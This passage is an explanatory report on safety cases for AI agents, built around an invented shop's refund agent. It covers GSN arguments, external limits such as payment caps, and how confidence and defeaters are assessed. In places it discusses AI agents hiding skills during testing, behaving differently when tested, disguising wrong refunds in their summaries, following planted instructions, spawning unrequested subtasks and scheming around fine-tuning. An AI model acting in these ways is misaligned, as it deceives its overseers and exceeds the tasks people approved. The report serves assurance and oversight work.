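An argument that the agent lacks an ability still holds in this case, if the shop has measured the ability correctly. The refund argument relies on inability only in A4, the assumption that the agent can't break into the gateway. An agent without the skill to break in poses no such risk, whatever its intentions. But an agent could also hide a skill during testing, and models gain new skills. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which is about the most capable models, predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that this won't last, because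 improving systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds. A4 may be safe to assume for the May 2026 model but doubtful for its successor.

Limits on an agent hold up best when they are enforced outside it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a strict version, in which an agent must attach to every tool call a mathematical proof that the call respects an agreed contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, an email instructs the agent to send the customer's passport to a fraudulent address. The Airlock blocks both calls, because the hotel lacks the required rating and the address is not the approved consulate's. It does not need to detect the agency's motive or the planted instruction.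 Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold even for a malicious agent, provided that the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools are sound.

The payment gateway works more simply but has the same advantage. It refuses any payment that would exceed the cap, whether the agent is careless, deceived or malicious. G2 depends on the shop trusting the gateway and whoever can change its settings, and on A3 and A4 being true.

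The argument fails where it relies on the agent behaving reliably. G3 and G4 rest on how the agent behaved in tests, which is weak evidence if it behaves differently on real tickets. Anything that makes the shop doubt one set of results is likely to make it doubt the other, so the two goals fail together.

Staff can still find and reverse wrong refunds, as long as they don't rely on the agent to find them. A deceptive or manipulated agent can make a wrong refund look right in its ticket summaries, so staff would need to read the customers' original messages and the delivery records.

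Without G3 and G4, nothing supports the weekly figure of $120. The shop still has the daily cap and a promise to correct errors within 30 days, so wrong refunds could reach $150,000 before staff reversed any of them. The finance director accepted $5,000 a day "until someone notices", which sets no total, and she probably did not have $150,000 in mind. If that is too much, a cap of $1,000 a day would reduce the maximum to $30,000 but give staff more work on busy days.

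This suggests that a safety argument should rely on the agent's reliable behaviour only for losses the organisation could bear, and on limits outside the agent for anything worse. The UK Ministry of Defence's general ranking of arguments supports a similar conclusion, though for different reasons. It puts proofs and repeatable measurements first, then statistical analysis, then independent review, and finally indirect reasons such as staff competence. The gateway test would rank above the replayed tickets, and a statement that the supplier employs good engineers would come last.

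### Patterns

If the shop gives ten agents permission to spend money, the safety arguments for them will look much alike. A GSN pattern is a reusable argument with blanks, such as "[Agent] keeps losses from [action] within what the firm has accepted". Special symbols show which parts the author should repeat, which are optional, and where to choose between alternatives. A pattern might require at least two of five forms of argument for a claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club wants every pattern to have a written description that includes when it applies and what work remains after someone has used it.

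Version 3 also introduced templates, which pair a single diagram with a table of values. In one example, the same template covers the brake and fuel software of an aircraft, and each row of the table lists a hazard and how the software might contribute to it. The shop could keep one diagram for all its spending agents and add rows for each new one. An empty cell is a problem, though, because readers can't tell whether the author meant to leave it blank or forgot to fill it in. (Lee and colleagues use the words differently. Their templates are blueprints for a complete safety case, and their patterns are smaller pieces of reasoning.)

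A good pattern passes on experience. An author who has never heard of planted instructions will find a goal about them in the refund pattern and have to address it. But authors can also reuse a pattern where its reasoning fails. If the shop reuses the refund pattern for an agent that emails customers, G5 becomes "Staff find and reverse wrong emails within 30 days", but staff can't reverse an email once it has been sent.

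Rushby points out that it is much easier to state the conditions for a single step than for a whole argument. He welcomes Yuan and Kelly's proposal to give authors "critical questions" to answer before they use a pattern. For an agent that can spend money, one such question would be whether staff can undo its actions.

### Modules for suppliers and sub-agents

The shop does not hold all the evidence it needs, because another company built the model. GSN lets authors divide an argument into modules, which different people or companies can write. Each module has an interface that lists the goals it offers to other modules, the goals that need outside support, and the context and assumptions for these goals. An author who relies on a goal from another module cites it as an "away goal".

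A model supplier might offer the goal "The model resists planted instructions in 99% of attempts" without revealing the argument behind it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a summary of Version 3's changes, gives protecting intellectual property as one use of interfaces when a firm builds other companies' products into its own. The shop can inspect the supplier's claim and its conditions but not the reasons for believing it, so it has to take the supplier's word or, as with G4, run its own test.

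Before the shop relies on an away goal, someone has to check that the two modules are compatible. GSN calls the record of this check a contract. The author matches each goal that needs support with one that provides it, compares their contexts, confirms that the cited elements exist, and judges whether the support is sufficient. In the standard's example, one goal requires a property to hold seven days a week, but the supporting goal covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is invalid even though the evidence for Monday to Friday is sound. The shop would have the same problem if the supplier had tested planted instructions only in English and the shop also received tickets in Spanish.

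A model update can invalidate a contract after the shop has accepted it. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers may change a model without notice, so the owner of a system can't freeze the configuration it tested. The shop should name the exact model version in the contract, as it did in record 14, and require notice of changes if it has the bargaining power. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests that authors consider giving a goal a new identifier when they change its scope or context. Citations of the old identifier would then no longer match, and somebody would have to look at them.

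Modules can also cover sub-agents. Suppose the refund agent passes part of its authority to a returns agent, which pays customers once their returned parcels arrive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that, besides identifying which credential such an agent uses, the system must establish whose authority it is exercising, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. A GSN module for the returns agent would include this information as context.

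Two modules can both be correct and still support a false conclusion when combined. Suppose each agent's module contains the goal "The gateway caps this agent's refunds at $5,000 a day", and the gateway applies a separate cap to each. Both goals are true, but the shop can lose $10,000 a day, twice what the finance director accepted. To prevent this, the contract's author has to show that one cap covers both agents together.

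That approach works for sub-agents that the shop knows about in advance, but an agent on a long task may create subtasks and delegate them as it goes. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* that checking permissions one tool at a time cannot establish that such an agent stays within the task a person approved. For example, the refund agent is allowed to look up orders and issue refunds. If it creates a subtask to compensate everyone whose parcel came late last year, each lookup and refund is permitted even though nobody asked for the subtask.

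Zhu and Wang propose that every change to the agent's plan come with evidence that the new plan stays within the approved task. The system checks again immediately before any protected action takes effect, and the agent's own description of a subtask does not authorize it. A safety argument for such an agent could not list every subtask, so it would need a goal about the mechanism that admits them. The conditions of Zhu and Wang's proofs, such as up-to-date information, would appear as assumptions under that goal.

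Rushby doubted in 2015 that GSN's modules could ensure that the person writing a claim and the person relying on it understood it the same way. Version 3 of GSN has since defined interfaces and contracts in more detail, but people still have to decide which context matters. The Safety-Critical Systems Club itself calls this extremely difficult for complex systems.

### How a well-formed diagram can be wrong

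The standard states that using GSN does not prove an argument true. It recommends that reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form, then ask whether the author has explained enough, and only then criticise the reasoning. They should also confirm that the evidence exists and supports the author's claims. Software can do some of the checks on form, such as finding loops or unsupported goals. The refund argument would pass these checks because every goal has evidence and every arrow follows GSN's rules, but it still has at least three serious faults.

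One is in G5, the goal that staff find and reverse wrong refunds within 30 days. The evidence for it is a monthly sample. If staff check one refund in five, they will find about one in five of the wrong ones, and the shop will never recover the rest. A sample can support the useful but much weaker claim that staff know roughly what share of refunds is wrong. The Safety-Critical Systems Club calls this a problem of coverage, and the remedy is either to check every refund or to weaken G5 and recalculate what follows from it.

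The limits also have a loophole. The gateway refuses an unapproved refund of $101, so G2 is true and the configuration test is sound. But the agent can refund a $400 order in four payments of $100 without anyone approving the total. The daily cap still works, but the $100 limit no longer ensures that a person checks large refunds. Ciliberto and colleagues accept the same limitation in their much stricter system, where enforcement cannot correct a contract that specifies the wrong thing.

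The argument's worst fault is that it leaves out record 14's trial, in which staff overruled the agent on 1.5% of refunds. G3 claims that at most 1% of refunds are wrong, and the argument supports this with the replayed tickets. If 1.5% is the true error rate, wrong refunds cost $120 a week and successful fraud adds $20, for a total of $140, which makes G1 false. The true rate may be lower, since staff may have overruled some refunds that the policy allowed, or the agent may have improved since the trial. But GSN has no rule that requires the author to mention the trial.

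The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly made diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, and that omissions are harder to find than faults in what is included. A reviewer who had only the diagram would have no reason to look for the trial, but anyone who had read record 14 would quickly notice the conflict. If someone raises that conflict as an objection, GSN has symbols for adding it to the diagram.

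## Confidence: how strongly the argument supports the permission

The refund agent's safety argument relies partly on G4, the goal that text planted in tickets obtains a refund in at most 1% of attempts. The evidence is a test in which all 300 attempts failed. Nobody at the shop knows whether G4 is true, so the finance director has to judge how strongly the test supports it. Engineers call this confidence. They can explain it in a second argument about why the evidence deserves trust, or try to express it as a number.

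When a claim contains a percentage, it is easy to confuse that percentage with the confidence in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in this one, so the 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is. The 1% in G4 is part of the claim about the agent, while confidence in G4 depends on the shop's evidence for that claim.

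### Confidence arguments

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list several ways software test results can mislead. Testers may choose cases that miss what matters, or test the wrong version. The "oracle", which is whatever decides if the program passed, may be faulty. In the planted-text test, for example, testers who looked only for payments could wrongly pass an agent that had promised some customers a refund by email.

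An author could deal with all these doubts inside the safety argument, but Hawkins and colleagues think this makes arguments long and rambling, because authors include material just in case it helps. Reviewers then lose sight of how each part reduces a risk. Hawkins and colleagues propose two linked arguments instead. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument, such as how the testers worked.

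The two arguments meet at "assurance claim points", which the author marks with small black rectangles on the diagram's arrows. A rectangle on an arrow between goals leads to the reasons why the smaller goals are enough to support the larger one. A rectangle on an arrow to a piece of evidence or context leads to the reasons for thinking that item suitable and trustworthy. For example, an argument that engineers have dealt with every hazard needs a confidence argument that they have identified every hazard, as *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* points out. Version 3 of GSN added confidence arguments as an extension to the notation, and the *Standard support* page for gsn2x, a drawing tool, lists the extension as fully supported.

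Hawkins and colleagues say a confidence argument should persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. Here is such an argument for the arrow between G4 and its test. Its details are invented, as is the shop.

- Goal: The planted-text test is good enough evidence for G4.
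  - Goal: There are grounds for trusting the test.
    - Solution: The test log, which shows that testers used support agent 2.3 on the May 2026 model.
    - Solution: The gateway's records, which show no payment on any of the 300 tickets.
    - Solution: A comparison with 40 past tickets that staff had marked as attempted fraud. The testers' methods match those in 31 of them.
  - Goal: The shop has identified the remaining gaps.
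    - Solution: A fraud analyst's review. She found that no tester hid text in a photograph, that no tester tried again after a refusal, and that the 300 texts were variations on 30 wordings.
  - Goal: These gaps are too small to matter. (Undeveloped)

The last goal has no support, and the comparison with past tickets suggests that it is false. In nine of the 40 real attempts (22.5%), the fraudster used a photograph or several messages, and the test covered neither. If 10% of such attempts succeed, they alone bring the overall success rate to 2.25%, more than twice the limit in G4. So the 300 test attempts do not resemble real ones closely enough. The shop can test the missing methods, or narrow G4 to the methods it has tested and have staff handle tickets with photographs.

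The safety argument included this doubt as an assumption that fraudsters use methods like the testers', but nobody had to defend that assumption there. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that each gap shows reviewers where to look for evidence against the claim. Using the analyst's list, for example, a tester could try a few photographs in an afternoon.

Writing a complete set of confidence arguments would take a lot of work. The refund argument has one step between goals, four pieces of evidence, and eleven contexts and assumptions, so the shop would have to write 16. It would be better to write them only where a mistake would be expensive, and G4 is a good candidate because a fraudster can exploit a weakness there repeatedly.

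### What 300 failures can show

Suppose the test attempts resemble real ones, and each independently has the same chance *p* of obtaining a refund. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% if *p* is 1%. Since 300 failures would be unlikely if *p* were 1% or higher, the test gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 1%. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

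The same test gives more confidence in a higher limit. It gives about 99.8% confidence that the rate is at most 2%, but only 78% that it is at most 0.5%. If one attempt had succeeded, confidence in the 1% limit would have fallen to about 80%.

The 95% is how often this kind of test would expose a success rate of 1%. It is not the probability that G4 is true, which also depends on what the shop believed before the test. The two figures are nearly equal for someone who initially thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Someone who had just read about a successful attack on a similar agent should have more doubt about G4 both before and after the test.

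The 1% upper bound assumes that the attempts are independent. If the ten versions of each wording always succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only 30 attempts, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

A fixed success rate also doesn't account for fraudsters learning. Suppose one wording in 200 works. A test of 300 unrelated wordings has a 22% chance of finding none that work. A fraudster who keeps trying will eventually find one and reuse it, so nearly all his later attempts will succeed. "At most 1% of attempts" may therefore describe the test fairly but be a poor prediction of the success rate after someone finds the weakness.

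### Combining confidence in several goals

The finance director's decision depends on G1, the goal that losses stay within what the firm has accepted, and G1 depends on G2 to G5. Suppose the shop's confidence is 0.99 in G2 (the gateway's limits), 0.95 in G3 (few wrong refunds), 0.90 in G4 and 0.95 in G5 (staff reverse the mistakes). These figures are illustrative, and the one for G4 is generous.

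If the four goals are independent, the probability that all are true is the product:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

Without independence, the shop can still calculate a lower bound by adding up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

1 − (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.79

The sum of doubts assumes the worst case, in which no two goals fail together. In the best case, the doubts overlap completely and the probability equals the confidence in the weakest goal, 0.90. The probability is therefore between 0.79 and 0.90. G3 and G4 both depend on the agent behaving in use as it did in tests, so they probably fail together more often than if they were independent, which would put the probability above 0.80.

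Both rules give lower scores to arguments with more parts, because each part could be false. Ten goals at 0.95 each give a product of 0.60 and a lower bound of 0.50. This makes sense as a probability that everything in the argument is true, but it gives authors who want a high score a reason to leave out doubts. For example, the refund argument assumes that the agent has no other way to pay out money. If the author turns this assumption into a goal with 0.95 confidence, the product falls from 0.80 to 0.76, even though the agent is no more dangerous than before and the argument is clearer.

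The rules can also be too pessimistic, because G1 may be true even if one of the smaller goals is false. For example, an error rate of 1.1% would make G3 false, but losses would still be below the limit if wrong refunds averaged $35 instead of $40.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

Researchers have developed more elaborate methods for dealing with these problems. One is a Bayesian network, which has a node for each uncertain matter and an arrow wherever one matter affects another. For each node, someone supplies a table of probabilities covering every combination of states of the nodes that affect it. Software calculates the remaining probabilities and updates the whole network when a fact becomes known. The shop could add a node for "the agent behaves differently in tests", with arrows to G3 and G4. Discovering that the agent does so would then lower confidence in both.

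Those tables need many numbers, and the output can look more exact than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build a small network to assess whether passing tests shows that software is correct. They admit that they invented the probabilities. According to their results, incorrect software passes 33% of the time, and 13% if engineers first check that the specification is easy to test. But in their printed table, incorrect software never has more than a 30% chance of passing, so the first result must be wrong. Recalculating from the printed figures gives about 14% and 8%. The check still helps, but a finance director who saw only the output could not notice this kind of error.

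A probability of 50% might mean that the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, or that there is no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an analyst assign some weight to "don't know". For example, she might give 0.6 to "G4 is true", 0.1 to "G4 is false" and 0.3 to "don't know". Her belief in G4 is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. More testing should narrow the gap between the two.

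Combining such judgements is difficult. Dempster's original rule assumes independent sources, and researchers have proposed many replacements without agreeing on one. Subjective logic, a related method, divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and has its own rules for combining opinions. It is still under development for this purpose. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, observe that GSN typically has no rules for deriving confidence and that existing methods based on subjective logic lack a uniform way to derive it.

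### Looking for implausible answers

Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, examined the claims and evidence for twelve proposed ways to calculate confidence, from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. For most, the only evidence was an example with a plausible answer. The other evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared calculated confidence with how safe real systems turned out to be.

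They then tried to reproduce each proposal's example and vary it until the answer became implausible. Where they could, they kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could dismiss a bad result as a misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose.

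One counterexample concerns a Bayesian method. In the original example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated hazards A and B, which is convincing only if there are no other hazards. The method's proposers put confidence in the completeness of the hazard list at 85%, and the method gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. Raising it to 99.9% gave 90.0% confidence that the system is safe. Lowering it to 0.1%, which means being almost certain that the engineers missed a hazard, still gave 86.4%.

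Another method gave different answers depending on how the author divided up the hazards. The evidence about one hazard was strongly negative, while 19 others were under control. The calculated support for safety was 0.765 when the author listed those 19 separately, but 0.079 when the author combined them into one, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown the methods to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service, though they do not say that the underlying theories are wrong. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems given low confidence ratings later have more accidents. Agreement between people would not be enough, since a method that rated every argument "medium" would be perfectly consistent.

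### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby's report is partly a reply to this criticism, but they do not defend reducing everything to a number. They had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single attribute captures confidence. In the new report, they acknowledge that numbers misled managers before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when the official risk estimates did not reflect engineers' serious doubts. But words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

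Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for objections and checking that the argument is logically sound before calculating confidence. An argument with a hazard list that almost nobody trusts would fail this check. If someone did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply the 90% confidence in the hazard controls by the 0.1% confidence in the list, giving 0.09% instead of 86%.

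By this standard, the shop should not have calculated 0.80 for G1 before dealing with the weak evidence for G5 and the trial that conflicts with G3.

Once an argument is sound, the right formula for confidence depends on how the smaller claims support the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the sum of doubts for every step, but they now distinguish several cases. The examples here are invented.

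| How the claims are related | Formula | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they support the same conclusion in different ways | 1 minus the product of the doubts | Two different tests of G4, at 0.90 and 0.80, give 0.98 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the risk | Weighted average | English tickets (80% of the risk) at 0.95 and Spanish tickets (20%) at 0.90 give 0.94 |
| Contained: one adds nothing to the other | The highest confidence | A full test at 0.90 and a repeat of part of it at 0.80 give 0.90 |
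| Cumulative: each step depends on those before it | Product, with each confidence assuming that the earlier steps succeeded | Staff notice a wrong refund (0.90) and then recover the money (0.80), which gives 0.72 |

Suppose the shop's own test gives 0.90 confidence in G4. The shop then hires outside security specialists to try to obtain refunds, and they fail, which on its own would justify 0.80 confidence. The two tests leave doubts of 0.10 and 0.20. If their weaknesses are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so confidence rises to 0.98.

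The method then multiplies this by the confidence that the tests are diverse and independent. If that is 0.90, the result is 0.88, which is lower than the 0.90 from the shop's own test. A second successful test should not make the shop less confident. Bloomfield and Rushby's example has the same problem. They combine 95% and 90% into 99.5%, then multiply by 90% and get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when people doubt the tests' independence, but the result is lower than the confidence from either test alone.

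A simple repair is to include the case where the specialists' test adds nothing, which leaves the shop with the 0.90 confidence from its own test. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90, or about 0.97.

Much of this remains subjective because people have to estimate the confidence in each piece of evidence, the weight of each part of the risk, and any adjustment for a weak step. They also have to choose the formula, which can affect the result more than the estimates do. From the same four figures for G2 to G5, they would get 0.79 if they added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 1, 0.95 if they took an equally weighted average, and more than 0.99999 if they treated the goals as diverse. The shop's calculation for G1 requires all four goals to hold, so a figure close to the original 0.80 is appropriate. A manager who wanted a higher figure could call the goals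 partitioned and report 0.95.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the objection that an average changes when an author divides up the claims differently. Claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the stronger one with ten smaller claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence. That is reasonable if assessors lower their confidence in the smaller claims themselves, since the formula does not include this adjustment. Their report includes no trial of the method with assessors, so it lacks the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for.

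### A cyber argument for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues tried the older rules on part of a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within the next five, and shutting down the model within one more.

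For illustration, they gave the evidence for these steps confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and allowed for doubts about the conditions under which it applied. Multiplying all the confidences gave about 0.22, and adding up the doubts gave a confidence of 0. To reach 0.95 confidence in this one claim, the developer would need about 0.993 in each of its seven parts, and a full safety case has many more parts. The newer formulas don't raise the result. When Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example, they treated it as cumulative, because each step depends on the one before, and again got 0.22.

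Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more repeatable way to estimate the starting probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and estimate again. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of people, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds continued until the estimates had a standard deviation below ten percentage points, with a limit of five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed less between rounds.

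They first checked the procedure on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. Its estimates were better calibrated than the human forecasts on this set, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then applied it to eight objections to the cyber argument. For seven, the estimated probability that the objection would stand was between 62% and 73%. For the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, it was 19%. Over ten repeated runs, the results typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

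This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but its accuracy on safety questions is unknown. Fifty instances of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts. The similarity of the probabilities given to such different objections is also a little suspicious. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence, and thought the process was useful mainly because it can improve the safety case.

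### What practitioners use

People who write safety cases for a living mostly avoid calculating confidence numerically. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them, from industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 used some form of review by other people. Twelve recorded defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of an argument, and nine used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system.

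Thirteen interviewees viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some felt that a number with no basis was worse than none, because managers who trust numbers in other areas of engineering might trust this one too. Others doubted that anyone could turn a judgement about evidence into a reliable figure, or wondered whose figure to believe when two assessors disagreed. The interviews are weak evidence about how well the methods work, because the interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and most had never used the methods on a real system. They are better evidence that an organization would have trouble finding people willing and able to use the methods.

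Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a method that doesn't use probabilities. An assessor marks each claim as true, false or uncertain. "True" and "false" require strong knowledge, which means the evidence is clear and representative, its source is trustworthy, the testers used sound methods, and somebody has looked for evidence against the claim. If the reason for a step in the argument is uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain too, however good the evidence for it.

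Their example is a program that finds cracks in photographs. In a test, it found cracks about as well as human experts looking at the same photographs. But nobody had ruled out that experts could find more cracks by inspecting the real structure, so the claim that the program matches expert inspection was uncertain. G4 has the same weakness. The test result is clear, but the planted texts don't represent all real attempts, so G4 and everything that depends on it would be uncertain.

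An assessor may still treat an uncertain claim as an assumption if the organisation can enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. For instance, the shop assumes at most 20 fraud attempts a week. It can't limit how many people try, but it could count suspicious tickets and suspend the permission when there are too many. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. The method's main drawback is that "uncertain" covers both a small doubt and a complete lack of evidence, which doesn't help a director decide how much more testing to pay for.

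### How much confidence a permission needs

Safety standards require more confidence where failure would do more harm. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes how they do this with integrity levels. Engineers assess the possible harm, assign a level, and follow development and testing requirements that become stricter as the level rises. In aviation software, the levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could kill several people. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

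Bloomfield and Rushby include a formula that helps with this decision. It combines the risk if the safety argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

overall risk = confidence × risk if right + (1 − confidence) × risk if wrong

If the refund argument is right, the shop expects to lose about $100 a week. If it is wrong, the loss might be $880, assuming staff missed most of the agent's mistakes during the trial. With 0.80 confidence in the argument, the expected loss is 0.80 × $100 + 0.20 × $880 = $256 a week, more than twice the $120 the finance director accepted. She could ask for better evidence, or decide that faster refunds are worth the extra money.

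Now suppose the shop wants to let another agent change its production database, which holds the live orders and customer accounts. Losing the database would cost $2 million. The chance of losing it in any week is one in a million if the safety argument is right and one in a hundred if the argument is wrong.

| | Refunds up to $100 | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Expected weekly loss if the argument is right | $100 | $2 |
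| Expected weekly loss if it is wrong | $880 | $20,000 |
| Expected weekly loss at 0.80 confidence | $256 | About $4,000 |
| Confidence needed to keep the expected loss to $256 | 80% | 98.7% |

Even 98.7% is probably too low for the database, because an average doesn't show the size of individual losses. The shop can absorb losing a few hundred dollars every week, but a single $2 million loss might close it.

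Testing alone cannot provide the missing confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is less than one in a million would take about three million independent trials without a failure. The strictest level in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours. Demonstrating even the rate of one in 100 million hours by testing a single system would take about 34,000 years.

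It is usually cheaper to limit the loss from a mistake than to gain more confidence in the agent. If the shop keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, and has practised restoring it, losing the database might cost $20,000 instead of $2 million. With confidence still at 0.80, the expected loss then falls from about $4,000 a week to about $40. For this permission, confidence in the backup therefore matters most, and in particular whether anyone has recently restored the whole database from it.

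## Challenge: what makes a safety argument contestable

The 1.5% error rate in record 14 is a reason to doubt the safety argument's claim that at most 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong. Engineers call such a reason a defeater. There are good methods for recording defeaters and working through them. Whether people outside the team that wrote the argument can raise one depends on the organisation and the law.

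### Three kinds of defeater

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) sorts defeaters by what they attack. Its example, adapted from Toulmin, is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen". The refund examples here are invented.

| Kind | What it attacks | Harry | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | He renounced his citizenship | More than 1% of refunds are wrong |
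| Undermining | The evidence | He was born in London | Engineers tested a copy of the payment gateway, not the one that pays customers |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | His parents were foreigners not settled in Bermuda, so his birth there did not make him British | Engineers sent the gateway one refund at a time, so the test doesn't show what happens when several arrive together |

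Only the rebutting defeater shows that Harry isn't British. If he was born in London, he may well be British, and if his parents were foreign, he could have gained citizenship later. Undermining and undercutting defeaters remove the reason for believing the claim, though it may still be true. That is serious enough for a permission, because the finance director accepted the risk based on those reasons.

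Someone then has to respond to the challenge. Under the rules in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a claim counts as unsupported as soon as someone attaches a doubt to it. If an investigation shows that the doubt is mistaken, the claim counts as supported again. If the doubt holds up, the argument's author has to revise the argument, change the system or, if the flaw is too small to matter, accept it as a remaining doubt.

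The shop's engineers can answer the doubt about the copied gateway by repeating the test on the live one and getting the same result. They record both the doubt and the answer so that the next person with the same worry can find them.

The doubt about simultaneous refunds is justified. The gateway can process ten requests at once and checks each against the same running total. If ten $100 refunds arrive when the total is $4,900, all go through and the day's total reaches $5,900. The finance director accepts the extra $900 as a remaining doubt and signs for it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a doubt to be accepted this way only if its risk is below an agreed threshold. They would also count the accepted doubts, since a hundred small ones may be too many even if ten are tolerable.

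The doubt about the error rate defeats the claim it challenges. Suppose two employees reread all 1,200 tickets from the trial and find 24 refunds that the policy did not allow, including ten that staff had approved. The error rate is then 2%, and the expected loss is $180 a week ($160 from wrong refunds and $20 from fraud), well above the accepted $120. The finance director can't rely on the claim until somebody finds out why the replayed tickets gave a rate of only 0.5%. Meanwhile, she can accept the higher loss, lower the limit, or have staff approve refunds again while engineers improve the agent.

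### Confidence from removing doubts

People usually make a safety argument by collecting support for a claim. Goodenough and colleagues propose listing the reasons to doubt the claim and eliminating them one at a time. They trace this method, now known as eliminative argumentation, to the philosopher Francis Bacon.

Their example is a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. There are four doubts about this claim, called rebutting defeaters, one for each block. A successful test that runs three of the blocks eliminates three of these doubts, so confidence in the claim is "3 out of 4", written 3/4. This is a count of the doubts eliminated and the doubts listed, not a 75% probability that the claim is true, which is why 2/4 must not be simplified to 1/2. A score of 0/4 means that nobody has eliminated any doubts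 yet, not that the claim is false.

The method helps in choosing tests, because a test adds confidence only if it eliminates a doubt. In the planted-text test, for example, 300 more variations on the same 30 wordings would add no confidence, but a few texts hidden in photographs might.

The score is easy to distort. Suppose engineers have eliminated one of three listed doubts about the gateway's limits, for a score of 1/3. An author who adds seven trivial doubts and dismisses them all raises the score to 8/10. An engineer who instead points out that any administrator can change the daily cap lowers the score from 1/3 to 1/4, even though she has found a real problem. The list of doubts is therefore more useful than the score.

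A more basic weakness is that people can't eliminate a doubt they haven't thought of. A score of 10/10 covers only the ten doubts on the list, and Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that no list is complete, partly because people use systems in ways their designers never imagined. Before the fraud analyst's review, the shop had not listed any doubts about photographs, so its score would have been the same whether the agent resisted them or paid out every time.

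Bloomfield and Rushby set a higher standard by requiring people to look hard enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Whether they have looked hard enough is still a judgement, so it matters a great deal who does the searching. People who write an argument share its assumptions and tend to look for confirmation.

### Recording a dispute, and arguing the opposite

Version 3 of GSN has a "dialectic extension" for adding objections to a diagram. The dispute about the error rate would look like this, again with indentation in place of arrows:

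- G3. Goal: At most 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong. (Crossed out)
  - CG1. Challenging goal: More than 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong.
    - CSn1. Solution: Recheck of the 1,200 trial refunds, of which 24 (2%) broke the policy.

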